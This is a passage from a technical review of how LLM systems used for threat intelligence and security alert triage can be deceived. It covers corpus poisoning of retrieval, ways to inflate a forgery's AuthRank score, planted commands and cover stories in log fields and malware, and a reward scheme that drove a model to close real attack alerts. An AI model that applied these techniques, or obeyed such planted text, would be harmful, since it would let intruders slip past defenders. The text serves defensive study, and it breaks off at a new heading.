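Forged reports can get in more easily when screening is too lenient. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, o3-mini and two specialised models caught most of the relevant articles but also accepted many that the experts had rejected. In the next stage, they count a web page as useful if it adds facts that the first article lacks, so a forged page full of invented detail would pass easily.

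Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, sorted the failures of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 by cause. Among general-purpose models, contradictory sources contributed to failures in 36% of cases, difficulty with unfamiliar threats in 34%, and false links between things that merely appear together in 20%. Honest sources often contradict each other. In 2021, for example, some advisories said a patch fully dealt with attacks on Microsoft Exchange, while others warned that the intruders' back doors remained after patching. A filter that treats disagreement as a sign of forgery could therefore remove the more accurate report.

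Meng and colleagues reduced these failures by filtering the retrieved material by date and source, and by telling models to describe conflicts and admit uncertainty. Failures caused by conflicting reports fell from 25% of cases to 4%. Failures caused by new patterns of attack fell less, from 22% to 8% in general-purpose models and from 28% to 11% in specialised ones, even though no attacker was trying to mislead the models.

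### How corpus poisoning works

Jia and colleagues describe corpus poisoning formally. Software converts the question q and each document d into a list of numbers, and sim(q, d) measures how similar the two lists are. Retrieval selects the k documents in the collection D that are most similar to the question:

C = the k documents in D with the highest sim(q, d)

The attacker adds a set of false documents, Dₘ, written to resemble a question that somebody is likely to ask. The attack succeeds if the retrieved set C contains at least M of them:

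|C ∩ Dₘ| ≥ M

M depends on the model and its safeguards, and without safeguards it is often 1. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted one false document for each question in a set drawn from Google searches, and Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer 73% of the time. When false documents made up 40% of the material, it did so 93% of the time.

A newly discovered threat is the easiest target because it is a data void. Suppose the collection has g genuine documents on a subject, fewer than k, and the attacker adds p false ones. Even if every genuine document ranks above every false one, the false ones take the places left over. As long as they rank above documents on other subjects, the number retrieved is at least:

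min(p, k − g)

If the system retrieves five reports and only one genuine report on a threat exists, four forgeries will take the other four places. For a well-known hacking group with 20 genuine reports, forgeries would have to outrank some of those reports to appear at all. Attackers also know about their own new servers before anyone else, so they can publish a false account before any genuine report exists.

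### Answering from each document separately

One defence is to stop a false document from affecting how the model reads the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this with RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) The model answers the question separately from each document, or each small group of documents, and the system then combines the answers.

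The simplest way to combine sources is a majority vote. Suppose a model has to use five documents to decide whether a server is hostile. The server is hostile, every honest document supports that answer, and every false one describes it as harmless.

| False documents | Votes for "hostile" | Votes for "harmless" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Hostile |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Hostile |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Hostile |
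| 3 | 2 | 3 | Harmless |

The vote still gives the right answer with two false documents but fails with three. If up to k′ of the k documents may be false, the right answer is sure to win when its lead among the other k − k′ documents is greater than k′. That lead is 3 when two documents are false, which is enough, but only 2 when three are false.

Real collections offer less protection than this because many honest documents don't answer the question. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents do not directly contain the answer. If two of the three honest documents in the example don't mention the server, two false ones outnumber the one that does. Xiang and colleagues point out that a person with only the documents to go on could not reliably find the right answer either, unless the useful honest documents outnumbered the false ones.

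Open-ended questions need another step, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answer based on each document and counts each keyword once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the documents again. A false document can therefore add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. But if copies of a false report are posted on different sites, each copy is still counted as if it were an independent source.

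On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. In their main tests, which allowed one false document in ten, Xiang and colleagues also proved that 38% of the answers would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works, which makes it a much stronger result than surviving a particular set of attacks. RobustRAG also reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

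Zhou and colleagues got worse results when they tested RobustRAG as a competitor to their own system. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker's answer appeared 27% of the time when a fifth of the material was false and 63% when three-fifths was. Accuracy without an attack was 61%, compared with 71% for ordinary retrieval. RobustRAG also needed 11 calls to the model per question and took 11 to 12 times as long. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

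### Removing suspicious documents

TrustRAG, Zhou and colleagues' system, tries to remove forgeries before the model answers. When an attacker has a language model write several false documents for the same question, the documents tend to be similar. TrustRAG therefore splits the retrieved documents into two clusters by similarity and discards a cluster that looks too uniform. It also checks how many words the documents share, to avoid discarding honest documents grouped with a single forgery.

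The model then generates relevant information from its training and compares this with the remaining documents. It groups the claims that agree, discards those that conflict and bases its answer on the more reliable information. The whole process takes about twice as long as ordinary retrieval.

On the Google questions, TrustRAG kept the attacker's success rate between 1% and 9% at every level of poisoning, and the model still answered at least 82% correctly. The comparison with the model's memory was essential, because with clustering alone a single planted document still succeeded half the time. Clustering detects forgeries that closely resemble one another, and a single forgery has no near-copies.

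The results at a poisoning rate of 100% show why this approach is weak for threat intelligence. The model still answered 83% of the questions correctly, but most of those answers presumably came from its training, since it could answer 70% of the questions without any documents. Its training would not cover a newly discovered attack.

*CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on questions about fictional events, which no model could have learned about in training. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. Changing the threshold for discarding a cluster did not solve the problem. The filter probably removes honest reports about a new event because they resemble each other, as forgeries do. But TrustRAG was the strongest of the defences that *CamoDocs* tested against the new attack it introduced. TrustRAG may therefore suit questions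 about long-established groups and flaws, but it could leave a team with almost nothing to read about a new group or flaw.

### Retrieving more documents

A simpler defense is to raise k, the number of documents retrieved, so that genuine documents dilute the false ones. Jia and colleagues call this knowledge expansion. Five planted documents could fill every place when k is 5, but only a tenth of the places when k is 50. This works if the collection has 45 genuine documents on the subject. For a new threat it may have only one, and the extra places would go to documents on other subjects.

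An attacker can also respond by generating more forgeries, which takes very little effort. With a larger k, the defender's model has to process a longer input for every question, or be called more times if it reads each document separately.

### Scoring the source

New claims are hard to check and forgers can copy the style of real reports, so Jia and colleagues propose judging a document by its source and by how much other work supports it. Their source credibility score, AuthRank, adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

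Threat reports rarely cite each other, and a report may cite another in order to refute it. AuthRank therefore has a language model, Gemma 2-27B, estimate from 0 to 1 how far a newer document continues the discussion in an older one. This number becomes the weight, w, of a link from the newer document to the older one. The basic score of document d is:

α(d) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ [w(e→d) ÷ total weight of all links from e] × α(e)

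Here n is the number of documents, β is 0.85, and the sum covers every document e that links to d. Each document starts with the same small score and adds 85% of its own score to the documents it builds on, split among them in proportion to the weights.

AuthRank then makes two adjustments. Beyond a chosen age, r, a document's score falls with each further month. If t is the document's age in months, the score becomes:

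α′(d) = α(d) × max(0, 1 − 0.01 × (t − r))

The author term, γ(d), is the average adjusted score of the author's earlier documents, or the average across authors if there are several. It gives a new report some credit before anyone has had time to build on it. The sum s(d) = α′(d) + γ(d) is then rescaled so that the lowest score in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1:

R(d) = (s(d) − lowest s) ÷ (highest s − lowest s)

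Consider a collection of four documents:

- A is a security company's report from 32 months ago.
- B is another company's follow-up from 10 months ago, which builds on A.
- C is a new report by the author of A. It builds on A with weight 0.6 and on B with weight 0.4.
- D is a new forged post by an unknown author. It has no links.

Each document starts with 0.15 ÷ 4 = 0.0375. Nothing links to C or D, so they stay there. The other two scores are:

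α(B) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.0375 = 0.0503

α(A) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0503 + 0.6 × 0.0375) = 0.0993

If scores start to fall after 12 months, A's score drops by 20%, to 0.0795. Only C has an author with earlier work in the collection, so only C gets an author term, which equals A's adjusted score.

| Document | Basic score | After time decay | Author term | Sum | AuthRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
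| A, original report | 0.0993 | 0.0795 | 0 | 0.0795 | 0.53 |
| B, follow-up | 0.0503 | 0.0503 | 0 | 0.0503 | 0.16 |
| C, new report, known author | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.0795 | 0.1170 | 1.00 |
| D, forged post | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.00 |

The forgery ranks last, as it should, but C would have had the same score if a newcomer had written it.

AuthRank uses these scores to rank documents in two passes. The system first retrieves the 2k documents most similar to the question, then keeps the k with the highest AuthRank. Adding similarity and authority together in one step could let a famous but irrelevant document displace a useful one. The model also receives the scores, with instructions to consider them.

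### How well source scores worked

Jia and colleagues first tried AuthRank on a general set of questions, with one to five false documents planted for each. In most cases it raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points. The documents had no authors or dates, so this test did not cover AuthRank's time decay or author term.

They then collected about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news, wrote five questions about hacking groups, and planted ten false passages for each question. The model answered four questions correctly, and for these the top scores were 0.85 to 0.94 among genuine sources and 0.25 to 0.33 among false ones. For the fifth question, about the purpose of the group Scattered Spider, the system retrieved only false passages. These scored at most 0.22, and the model declined to answer.

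The fifth result is more informative than the other four, because these groups are famous and the model may have known some of the answers from training. It shows that re-ranking doesn't help when every retrieved document is false, but a model given the low scores may still withhold an answer. Under the formula, an attacker can deliberately make every retrieved document false by planting at least 2k documents that resemble the question more closely than the genuine ones.

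To test AuthRank on a new threat, the researchers also wrote a fictional company's blog post that declared a web address harmless before an attacker was due to use it. Without AuthRank, the model repeated that the address was harmless. With AuthRank, the post scored 0.05, and the model answered that the address's status was unknown because it had no reliable sources. This answer is right if an analyst then looks into the address, but the attacker still gets through if the software treats "unknown" as "no threat found".

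Jia and colleagues acknowledge that six examples are too few to estimate a success rate. They did not compare AuthRank with RobustRAG or TrustRAG, since they intend it to work alongside methods that examine content.

### Bought, borrowed and missing reputations

The tests assumed that the attacker did not know about the scoring. An attacker who did could build a reputation by publishing documents that support each other. Suppose the forger in the four-document example adds two more posts that build on D. With six documents, each starts with 0.15 ÷ 6 = 0.025, and D's score becomes:

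α(D) = 0.025 + 0.85 × (0.025 + 0.025) = 0.0675

Document A now has 0.0530 after time decay and C has 0.0780 with its author term, so the forgery has moved from last place to second. If the invented author of D also signs one of the supporting posts, that post gets an author term of 0.0675 and a total of 0.0925, the highest in the collection. Outranking a large collection of well-connected reports would take more effort, but a language model can write the extra posts.

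An attacker can also get a forged report linked to genuine ones. Jia and colleagues found that their system sometimes made this mistake, largely because the malicious documents also contained true statements. They chose not to let documents lower each other's scores, because attackers could use such negative links to discredit real reports.

A forgery can also gain credibility from the distributor that carries it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a paper on how a single fake news article changes the forecasts of systems built on language models, cites a case from September 2021. GlobeNewswire, an established distributor, published a fraudulent press release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. A score based on the distributor's record would have made the release look more credible.

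Jia and colleagues suggest giving a starting authority score only to documents by a small group of verified authors, or requiring several authors to agree. Under the first rule, the three forged posts above would have no score to pass to each other and would all stay at zero. An honest newcomer's report would also stay at zero unless a verified author built on it.

That drawback is serious because the first report of a threat is often the most valuable, and it may come from someone with no record, as with the early Twitter posts about software flaws mentioned above. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine new reports. Until someone does, it is safer to send low-scoring reports to an analyst than to delete them. Software that builds blocklists would then hold back new indicators from unknown sources until someone has checked them, which gives attackers some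 extra time.

### Newer attacks and defences

Xiang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that did well in their designers' own tests. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG against forgeries with varied style and reasoning, and the attack success rate stayed below 10%. But the model could often answer the test questions from memory.

*InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that splits a falsehood across several documents. No single document states the false conclusion, but the model reaches it by combining them. This gets around filters that judge each passage on its own. Having the model read each document separately should in principle stop the attack, but it would also prevent the model from combining accurate information from different documents. Analysts often need to combine sources this way, for instance when one report names a server and another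 names the group that rents it.

*TRIS* (2026) proposes three filters between retrieval and the answer. The first compares documents using more than one similarity model, because a text tuned to rank highly in one may look out of place in another. The second looks for documents that combine text written to be retrieved with text that makes the false claim. The third uses a language model to check whether the content is consistent. The reasoning is that a forgery has to meet several demands at once and will probably show signs of at least one of them. This is plausible for subjects that many documents already cover, but on a new subject a forger has little competition and may not need to tune the text at all.

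ReliabilityRAG (2025), which is designed for web search, and PRA-RAG (2026) also aim for mathematical guarantees like RobustRAG's. Such guarantees can help when a team has several independent honest reports, but not when it has none. In the first hours of a new threat, the team therefore still needs evidence from outside the reports, such as its organisation's own logs or a call to the supposed author.

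## Cover stories in security alerts and logs

An organisation's own software writes its logs, so they are better evidence about a new threat than a report by an unknown author. But an intruder supplies some of what that software records, such as the command line in the opening example.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) reports that large security teams receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, very few of which are real break-ins. Many of the alerts come from rules that correctly match a suspicious pattern in legitimate activity. An engineer who logs in at 3 a.m. to fix a fault may set off the same rule as a thief using the engineer's password, and an investigator needs local knowledge to tell them apart.

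Vendors already sell models that triage alerts. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* describes a product that classifies alerts without step-by-step human input and records its reasons. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that Google's equivalent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and can support closing them. Google keeps analysts in charge of "critical, high-impact actions". Closing an alert can also have a high impact, even though it changes nothing immediately, because it can leave an intruder undetected.

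### The fields an intruder writes

Pandey and Bhujang list log fields that an outsider can write to, including the web address a visitor requests, the description a browser sends of itself, the contents of a request, domain name lookups and the username in a failed login. Canale adds fields that an intruder can write to once inside, such as the path and command line of the intruder's own program, or the reason typed into a request for emergency access. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds the names of stored files, and argues that designers should always assume the adversary wrote some of the log. It warns that setting decoys for intruders increases this exposure, presumably because decoys draw more of the intruders' text into the log.

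The deceptive text in these studies is of four main types:

- a command, which tells the model what to conclude
- false authority, which attributes an approval or order to someone senior
- imitation of system output, which copies the format of the surrounding software so that a forged verdict looks official
- a cover story, which describes the hostile activity as ordinary work.

The first three usually make sense only if a model is reading. A cover story would look the same in a log that only people read, so searching for text aimed at AI would not find it.

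### Commands, false authority and imitation

Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial log entries for attacks such as password guessing and database break-ins. Each test used 200 entries, 120 of them malicious, and they added deceptive text to one field of every malicious entry. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. For each of these three tasks, they tested four kinds of deceptive text (commands, commands disguised as encoded data, false authority and imitation) against four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions.

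The first level had no defence. The second put a label around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that blanked out suspicious keywords. The fourth kept the labels and dropped the filter, but limited the model to a short menu of answers. The attacker's average success rate was lowest at this fourth level. The table shows how often each type of text succeeded with no defence and with the menu.

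| Type of text | Malicious entry labelled benign | Misleading summary | Advice to take no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| Disguised command | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitation of system output | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |

Plain commands never got a model to label a malicious entry benign, at any level of defence. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from the findings of earlier studies, and it predicted that such commands would succeed 92% of the time against a model with no defences. They suggest that developers have trained models to resist the best-known wording. A security team that tests its system only with plain commands could therefore wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

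The model did worst at summaries. With no defence, imitation made it leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that no action was needed in 96% of cases. None of those summaries contained an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that looked for one would have missed them all.

Across all tasks and types of text, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the menu. Those averages include two types that almost never worked. For false authority and imitation alone, the average fell from about 50% to 24%. The best defence also depended on the attack. Under false authority, the model labelled 15% of malicious entries benign when it had only the field labels, but 33% when it also had the menu. This difference is unlikely to be chance, since the margin of error was 7 to 9 points.

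These figures come from one older model, and other models behave very differently. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models that could run repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. Telling the models not to carry out any fixes reduced the rate to zero for most of them, but only to 30% for Llama.

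*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models. These attacks had wider aims than Pandey and Bhujang's, including false alarms and leaks of information, so the figure does not directly contradict their zero. Still, it would be unsafe to assume from their results that commands no longer work. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%.

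### Deceptive text in real malware

Attackers have begun to put text in malware that is meant to mislead AI models. In June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained an instruction for any model reading the code to declare it clean. It did not fool OpenAI's o3 or GPT-4.1. The program looked like an unfinished experiment, and the researchers could only guess why it was written.

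Koi's *Two years, 17k downloads* describes a malicious software package that combined a command with a claim that its code was legitimate and already tested. Koi does not know whether it fooled any security tool. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that instead opens with text meant to make a model refuse to read further. Older detection methods, which match patterns in the code or watch what it does, still work on such files.

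Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) measured the effect of false safety notices. In March 2026 the company, which runs customers' scripts on its network, found a script containing thousands of lines of notices to AI systems stating that the code was safe. It then added similar notices, as comments, to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, and tested seven models on them. In one of the cheaper models, as few as 20 comments cut detection from 90% to 67%. When comments made up more than a quarter of a file, detection rose to 99% because the repetition made the deception obvious.

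Cloudflare concludes that notices mislead models most when they make up less than 1% of a file. Average detection for those files was 53%, compared with 67% for files without notices. Part of that drop may be due to file size, since notices make up such a small share mainly in very large files. The models found almost all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of the notices.

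Deleting comments before a model reads the code is an easy fix, because comments don't affect what the program does. Log fields are harder to delete because they may contain evidence of the attack. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid obeying planted text either by processing it as data or by suppressing it, and that a test that only counts obedience can't distinguish the two. If a triage model leaves a forged approval out of its summary, it has resisted the attack, but the analyst misses a strong sign that someone is tampering with the log.

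### Attacks lost without deception

Canale, an independent researcher, measured the mistakes a triage model makes before anyone tries to fool it. The test used a simulated company with 200 employees, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The company faced 26 types of attack, mixed with legitimate activity that resembled them. One two-day run, of which the last day and a half was scored, included 73 attacks. The detection software found 39 of them and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. Each alert then went to a model.

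| Model | False alarms a day | Alerts closed that showed the model an attack | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also about a third or more of the detected attacks. In this run, a tenth of the fields an attacker could write to contained planted commands. These probably made little difference, so the losses in the table are mostly ordinary mistakes. In a separate test, Canale compared the same attacks with and without planted commands in every field the attacker controlled. The commands led Flash-Lite to close one attack and to keep three that it would otherwise have closed. They did not lead Gemini 4 to close any.

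The prompt may have contributed to them by telling the models that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, which is true but encourages them to close alerts. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on system logs from 51 scenarios and found the opposite bias. On most tasks, the models often reported harmless activity as an attack. The two studies used different logs and prompts, so neither shows which bias models have in general.

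A team therefore has to measure both kinds of error on its own alerts, and vendors' figures may not help. CrowdStrike says its triage product agrees with the company's human analysts more than 98% of the time. But if nearly all the alerts were false alarms, a product that closed every alert would also score well, as in Karlsen and Eilertsen's test.

### Cover stories that adapt

Canale then added the adaptive attacker mentioned earlier, which ran on Flash-Lite. It had up to eight attempts at each attack when the triage model was Flash-Lite, and up to four when it was Gemini 4. The budget ran out after 28 attacks on Gemini 4. The percentages below exclude attacks that the model closed even without added text.

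| Triage model | Attacks tested | Closed with no added text | Success after 1 attempt | Within 4 | Within 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46 | 19 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 28 | 4 | 17% | 17% | not tested |

Flash-Lite closed 34 of the 46 attacks, including its unprompted mistakes, and Gemini 4 closed 8 of the 28. The texts that worked were cover stories that presented the activity as routine or authorised work, sometimes with an invented reference number, and gave the model no orders.

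Most attempts failed, and in more than 80% the model called the activity malicious. An intruder who needs several tries would therefore leave a trail of suspicious events. Real intruders would also rarely see the model's verdict, and might have to guess it from whether anyone cut off their access. However, the attacker in this test was a small, cheap model, and a better one might write more convincing cover stories.

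### Why "treat it as data" does not help

In all of Canale's tests, the prompt included a rule to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. But a cover story, like the false degree in the CV example, contains no instructions.

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen account to request emergency access and gives routine maintenance as the reason. A model that follows the rule perfectly will correctly record that the user gave this reason, but it makes a mistake if it also treats the reason as true. An intruder can type the same words as an honest engineer, so by Bayes' theorem the words should hardly change the odds of an attack.

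A record that the intruder cannot write, such as the maintenance schedule or the list of open incidents, would help a model judge whether an explanation is true. Canale gave the models some records of this kind, including each person's role, usual hours and on-call status. When Canale withheld them from Flash-Lite, the share of all attacks that reached analysts fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. But the models had no list of approved work to check a reference number against. Telling a model to distrust every explanation would not replace such a list, because it would only shift the model's response bias.

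### How the policy gate works

Canale recommends a four-step design that assumes the model will sometimes believe a false story and limits what it can do as a result.

1. A rare and severe signal, such as a program breaking out of its isolated environment, goes straight to an analyst.
2. Software combines the weaker signals about each person, device or program into a risk score between 0 and 1, and raises an alert when the score reaches 0.7 with enough support.
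3. If the score is 0.9 or more, the alert goes to an analyst and the model never sees it.
4. The model reads the remaining alerts. It can close one only with a verdict of "benign" and a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, and everything else goes to an analyst.

Each new signal raises the risk score according to its weight, w, which is lower for rules that fire often:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w)

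Suppose a program produces two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.6. The risk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the model is allowed to decide. A third signal with a weight of 0.5 raises the risk to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the alert goes to an analyst. An intruder cannot lower the score by writing an explanation in a log field. However, the score halves every six hours, so an intruder who spreads the same actions over several days may stay below the threshold.

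The design also shares risk between linked identities, so a signal about a laptop raises the risk assigned to its owner and to the programs the owner runs. As a result, one attack usually sets off several alerts, and some of them may contain no text from the intruder.

### Results with the gate

In three simulated runs, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of what Gemini 4 decided, and whether the other 25 did depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but this hid none of the 25 attacks from analysts because each still had another alert open.

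Canale then fixed the design and generated three fresh runs, which make a fairer test. Of the 128 attacks the software detected, 23 depended on Gemini 4, which erased four. Gemini 4 can also give different answers to the same prompt. It kept one attack in the main run but closed it when Canale repeated the test unchanged.

The adaptive attacker had few targets, because only eight of the 25 exposed attacks had a field that an intruder could write. One of those was the attack that Gemini 4 closed on the repeat. The attacker erased none of the other seven in four rounds. It twice got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert remained. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since zero successes in seven is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%.

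### The daily trade-off

Each run was scored over a day and a half, so the results can be converted into daily rates. The last column shows the number of false alarms removed divided by the number of attacks lost.

| Design | False alarms a day, before and after the model | False alarms removed a day | Detected attacks lost a day | False alarms removed per attack lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, no gate | 32.7 → 2.7 | 30.0 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
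| Gemini 4, no gate | 32.7 → 3.3 | 29.4 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 4 with gate, first three runs | 17.8 → 5.8 | 12.0 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 4 with gate, fresh runs | 20.0 → 5.8 | 14.2 | 0.9 | 16 |

Google puts a typical manual review at 30 minutes. If each false alarm takes an analyst that long, Gemini 4 without the gate saves nearly 15 hours of work a day but misses eight attacks. With the gate, it saves six or seven hours and misses fewer than one.

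The gate accounts for only part of the improvement, because the gated design also had better detection software in front of the model. Canale separated the two effects by replaying the same alerts from the first three runs through different designs. With the better software but no gate, Gemini 4 missed four attacks. Requiring high confidence and a risk below 0.9 prevented all four misses but added 2.5 false alarms a day. That is about three extra false alarms, or an hour and a half of an analyst's time, for each miss prevented. Checking the risk before calling the model, instead of afterwards, changed no decisions but reduced the number of calls by 19%.

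The simulated company also suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real company of its size. The number of attacks lost depends on how many occur, while false alarms come mostly from normal business. If the software detected one real attack a month and the simulated loss rates held, Gemini 4 without the gate, which lost 31% of detected attacks, would erase about one every three months. With the gate, it lost 4 of 255 attacks across the six runs, or about one every five years at the same detection rate. These rough extrapolations suggest that a team could use an ungated model for months before losing an attack, and would then have no closed case showing the loss.

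### Where the gate is weak

One of the gate's conditions relies on the confidence the model states. Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to replace Gemini for organisations that cannot send their logs outside. It stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because all its training examples did, so the confidence rule never stopped it. After one pass through the training examples, it erased 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its judgement. After two passes it erased none, though it left 10.2 false alarms a day. The risk rule does not use the model's output, so it would also limit a deliberately sabotaged model, such as the poisoned alert investigator described earlier.

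Further training with rewards made the model more likely to close attacks of types it had not seen. The reward was +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, +0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and 0 for sending a false alarm. If p is the chance that an alert is a real attack, the average rewards are:

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst: 0.5p

These rewards favour closing an alert whenever p, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4. In six training runs, the share of unfamiliar attack alerts that the model closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale suggests, but does not prove, that the incentive explains this rise. Raising the penalty for closing an attack alert to −5 had mixed results.

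A gate also cannot help with an attack that raises no alert. In the first three runs, the software detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types. Its logs were also unrealistically complete. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover a single source, Canale's software found the intruders only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

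Pandey and Bhujang's logs were also artificial. Real log systems truncate and reformat fields, which could spoil a deceptive text or make it more effective. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* tests which attacker-written fields survive in a working log system and reach the models that read its logs.

### Asking for evidence before closing

A gate could also use conditions other than risk and confidence. Tsegai and colleagues tested five designs in which a model searches the logs itself before deciding. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from attacks, even though nobody had planted deceptive text, partly because the models treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. When their searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

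Their alternative splits the work among several copies of the model. One proposes a verdict, another looks for evidence against it, and a third decides, with a stricter standard for closing an alert than for escalating it. This design missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. Since 18% of the alerts were real attacks, very few escalations were false alarms. The test was easy in some respects, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules that no harmless activity in the sample had set off.

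Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite the specific fields behind any "benign" verdict and having the software track where each field came from. An automatic check could then block the model from closing an alert based only on fields an outsider can write. That would stop most of the cover stories in Canale's tests, but it would also send an analyst every honest explanation that no other record supports. Neither study measured how many there would be.

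## Deception in intelligence triage and analysis

An intruder on a company's network controls a few log fields, but a hostile state may control a human source, a radio channel and a group of news sites at once, and use them all to support the same false story. Intelligence services dealt with this kind of deception long before language models existed, so their safeguards are a natural starting point for anyone who gives a model part of the intelligence work.

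### What agencies use models for

The CIA's best-known tool is Osiris, a chatbot that draws on unclassified material that is public or commercially available. While William Burns was director, the agency's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, told the Associated Press that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used it (SecurityWeek, *Insider Q&A*). He said the CIA used language models mainly for summarisation, because nobody can read everything that arrives in a day. People still weighed the importance of incoming information and judged those who supplied it, and he said the agency did not have machines replicate any of that work.

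The plans have since grown. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports an April speech in which the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would triage material, flag trends, help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. He also said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in writing it, and that the coworkers should be in every analytic platform within two years.

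Ellis said that AI would not do the analysts' thinking. But an analyst who edits a model's draft of the key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment, starts from the model's interpretation of the evidence. The agency's director accepts some of this risk. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) promised to take "smart risks" with new technology rather than wait for a risk-free approach, and said that only people can decide which path to follow.

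At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages so that analysts can find the few relevant intercepts among millions, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, quotes the NSA's cybersecurity chief, who expects AI to do work that now takes days or weeks "much faster".

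### From collection to the analyst's queue

Intelligence triage starts with news, social media posts, intercepts, images, and reports from human sources and allied services. Software transcribes and translates what it can, then ranks the items by urgency and by relevance to the agency's requirements, which are the questions policymakers want answered. An analyst reads the highest-ranked items and perhaps a summary of the others, which go into a searchable store.

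If 10,000 items arrive and an analyst has time to read 100, the ranking determines which 9,900 the analyst won't read. A planted falsehood has to reach the top 100 or influence the summary to mislead the analyst, but a true warning can go unnoticed if it is ranked too low. Mulchandani's rule that people judge the sources applies only to the items that triage lets through.

Ranking by relevance doesn't remove falsehoods. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies. In one, GPT-4 scored 0.94 out of 1 at identifying Twitter posts relevant to cybersecurity, on a measure that combines precision and recall. In another, Niu and colleagues examined 1.96 million posts from communities of open-source investigators, mostly people following the war in Ukraine, and classed 9% as misinformation. Because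 well-made false posts are also relevant, a model could select relevant posts perfectly and still pass on that 9%.

### One story through several channels

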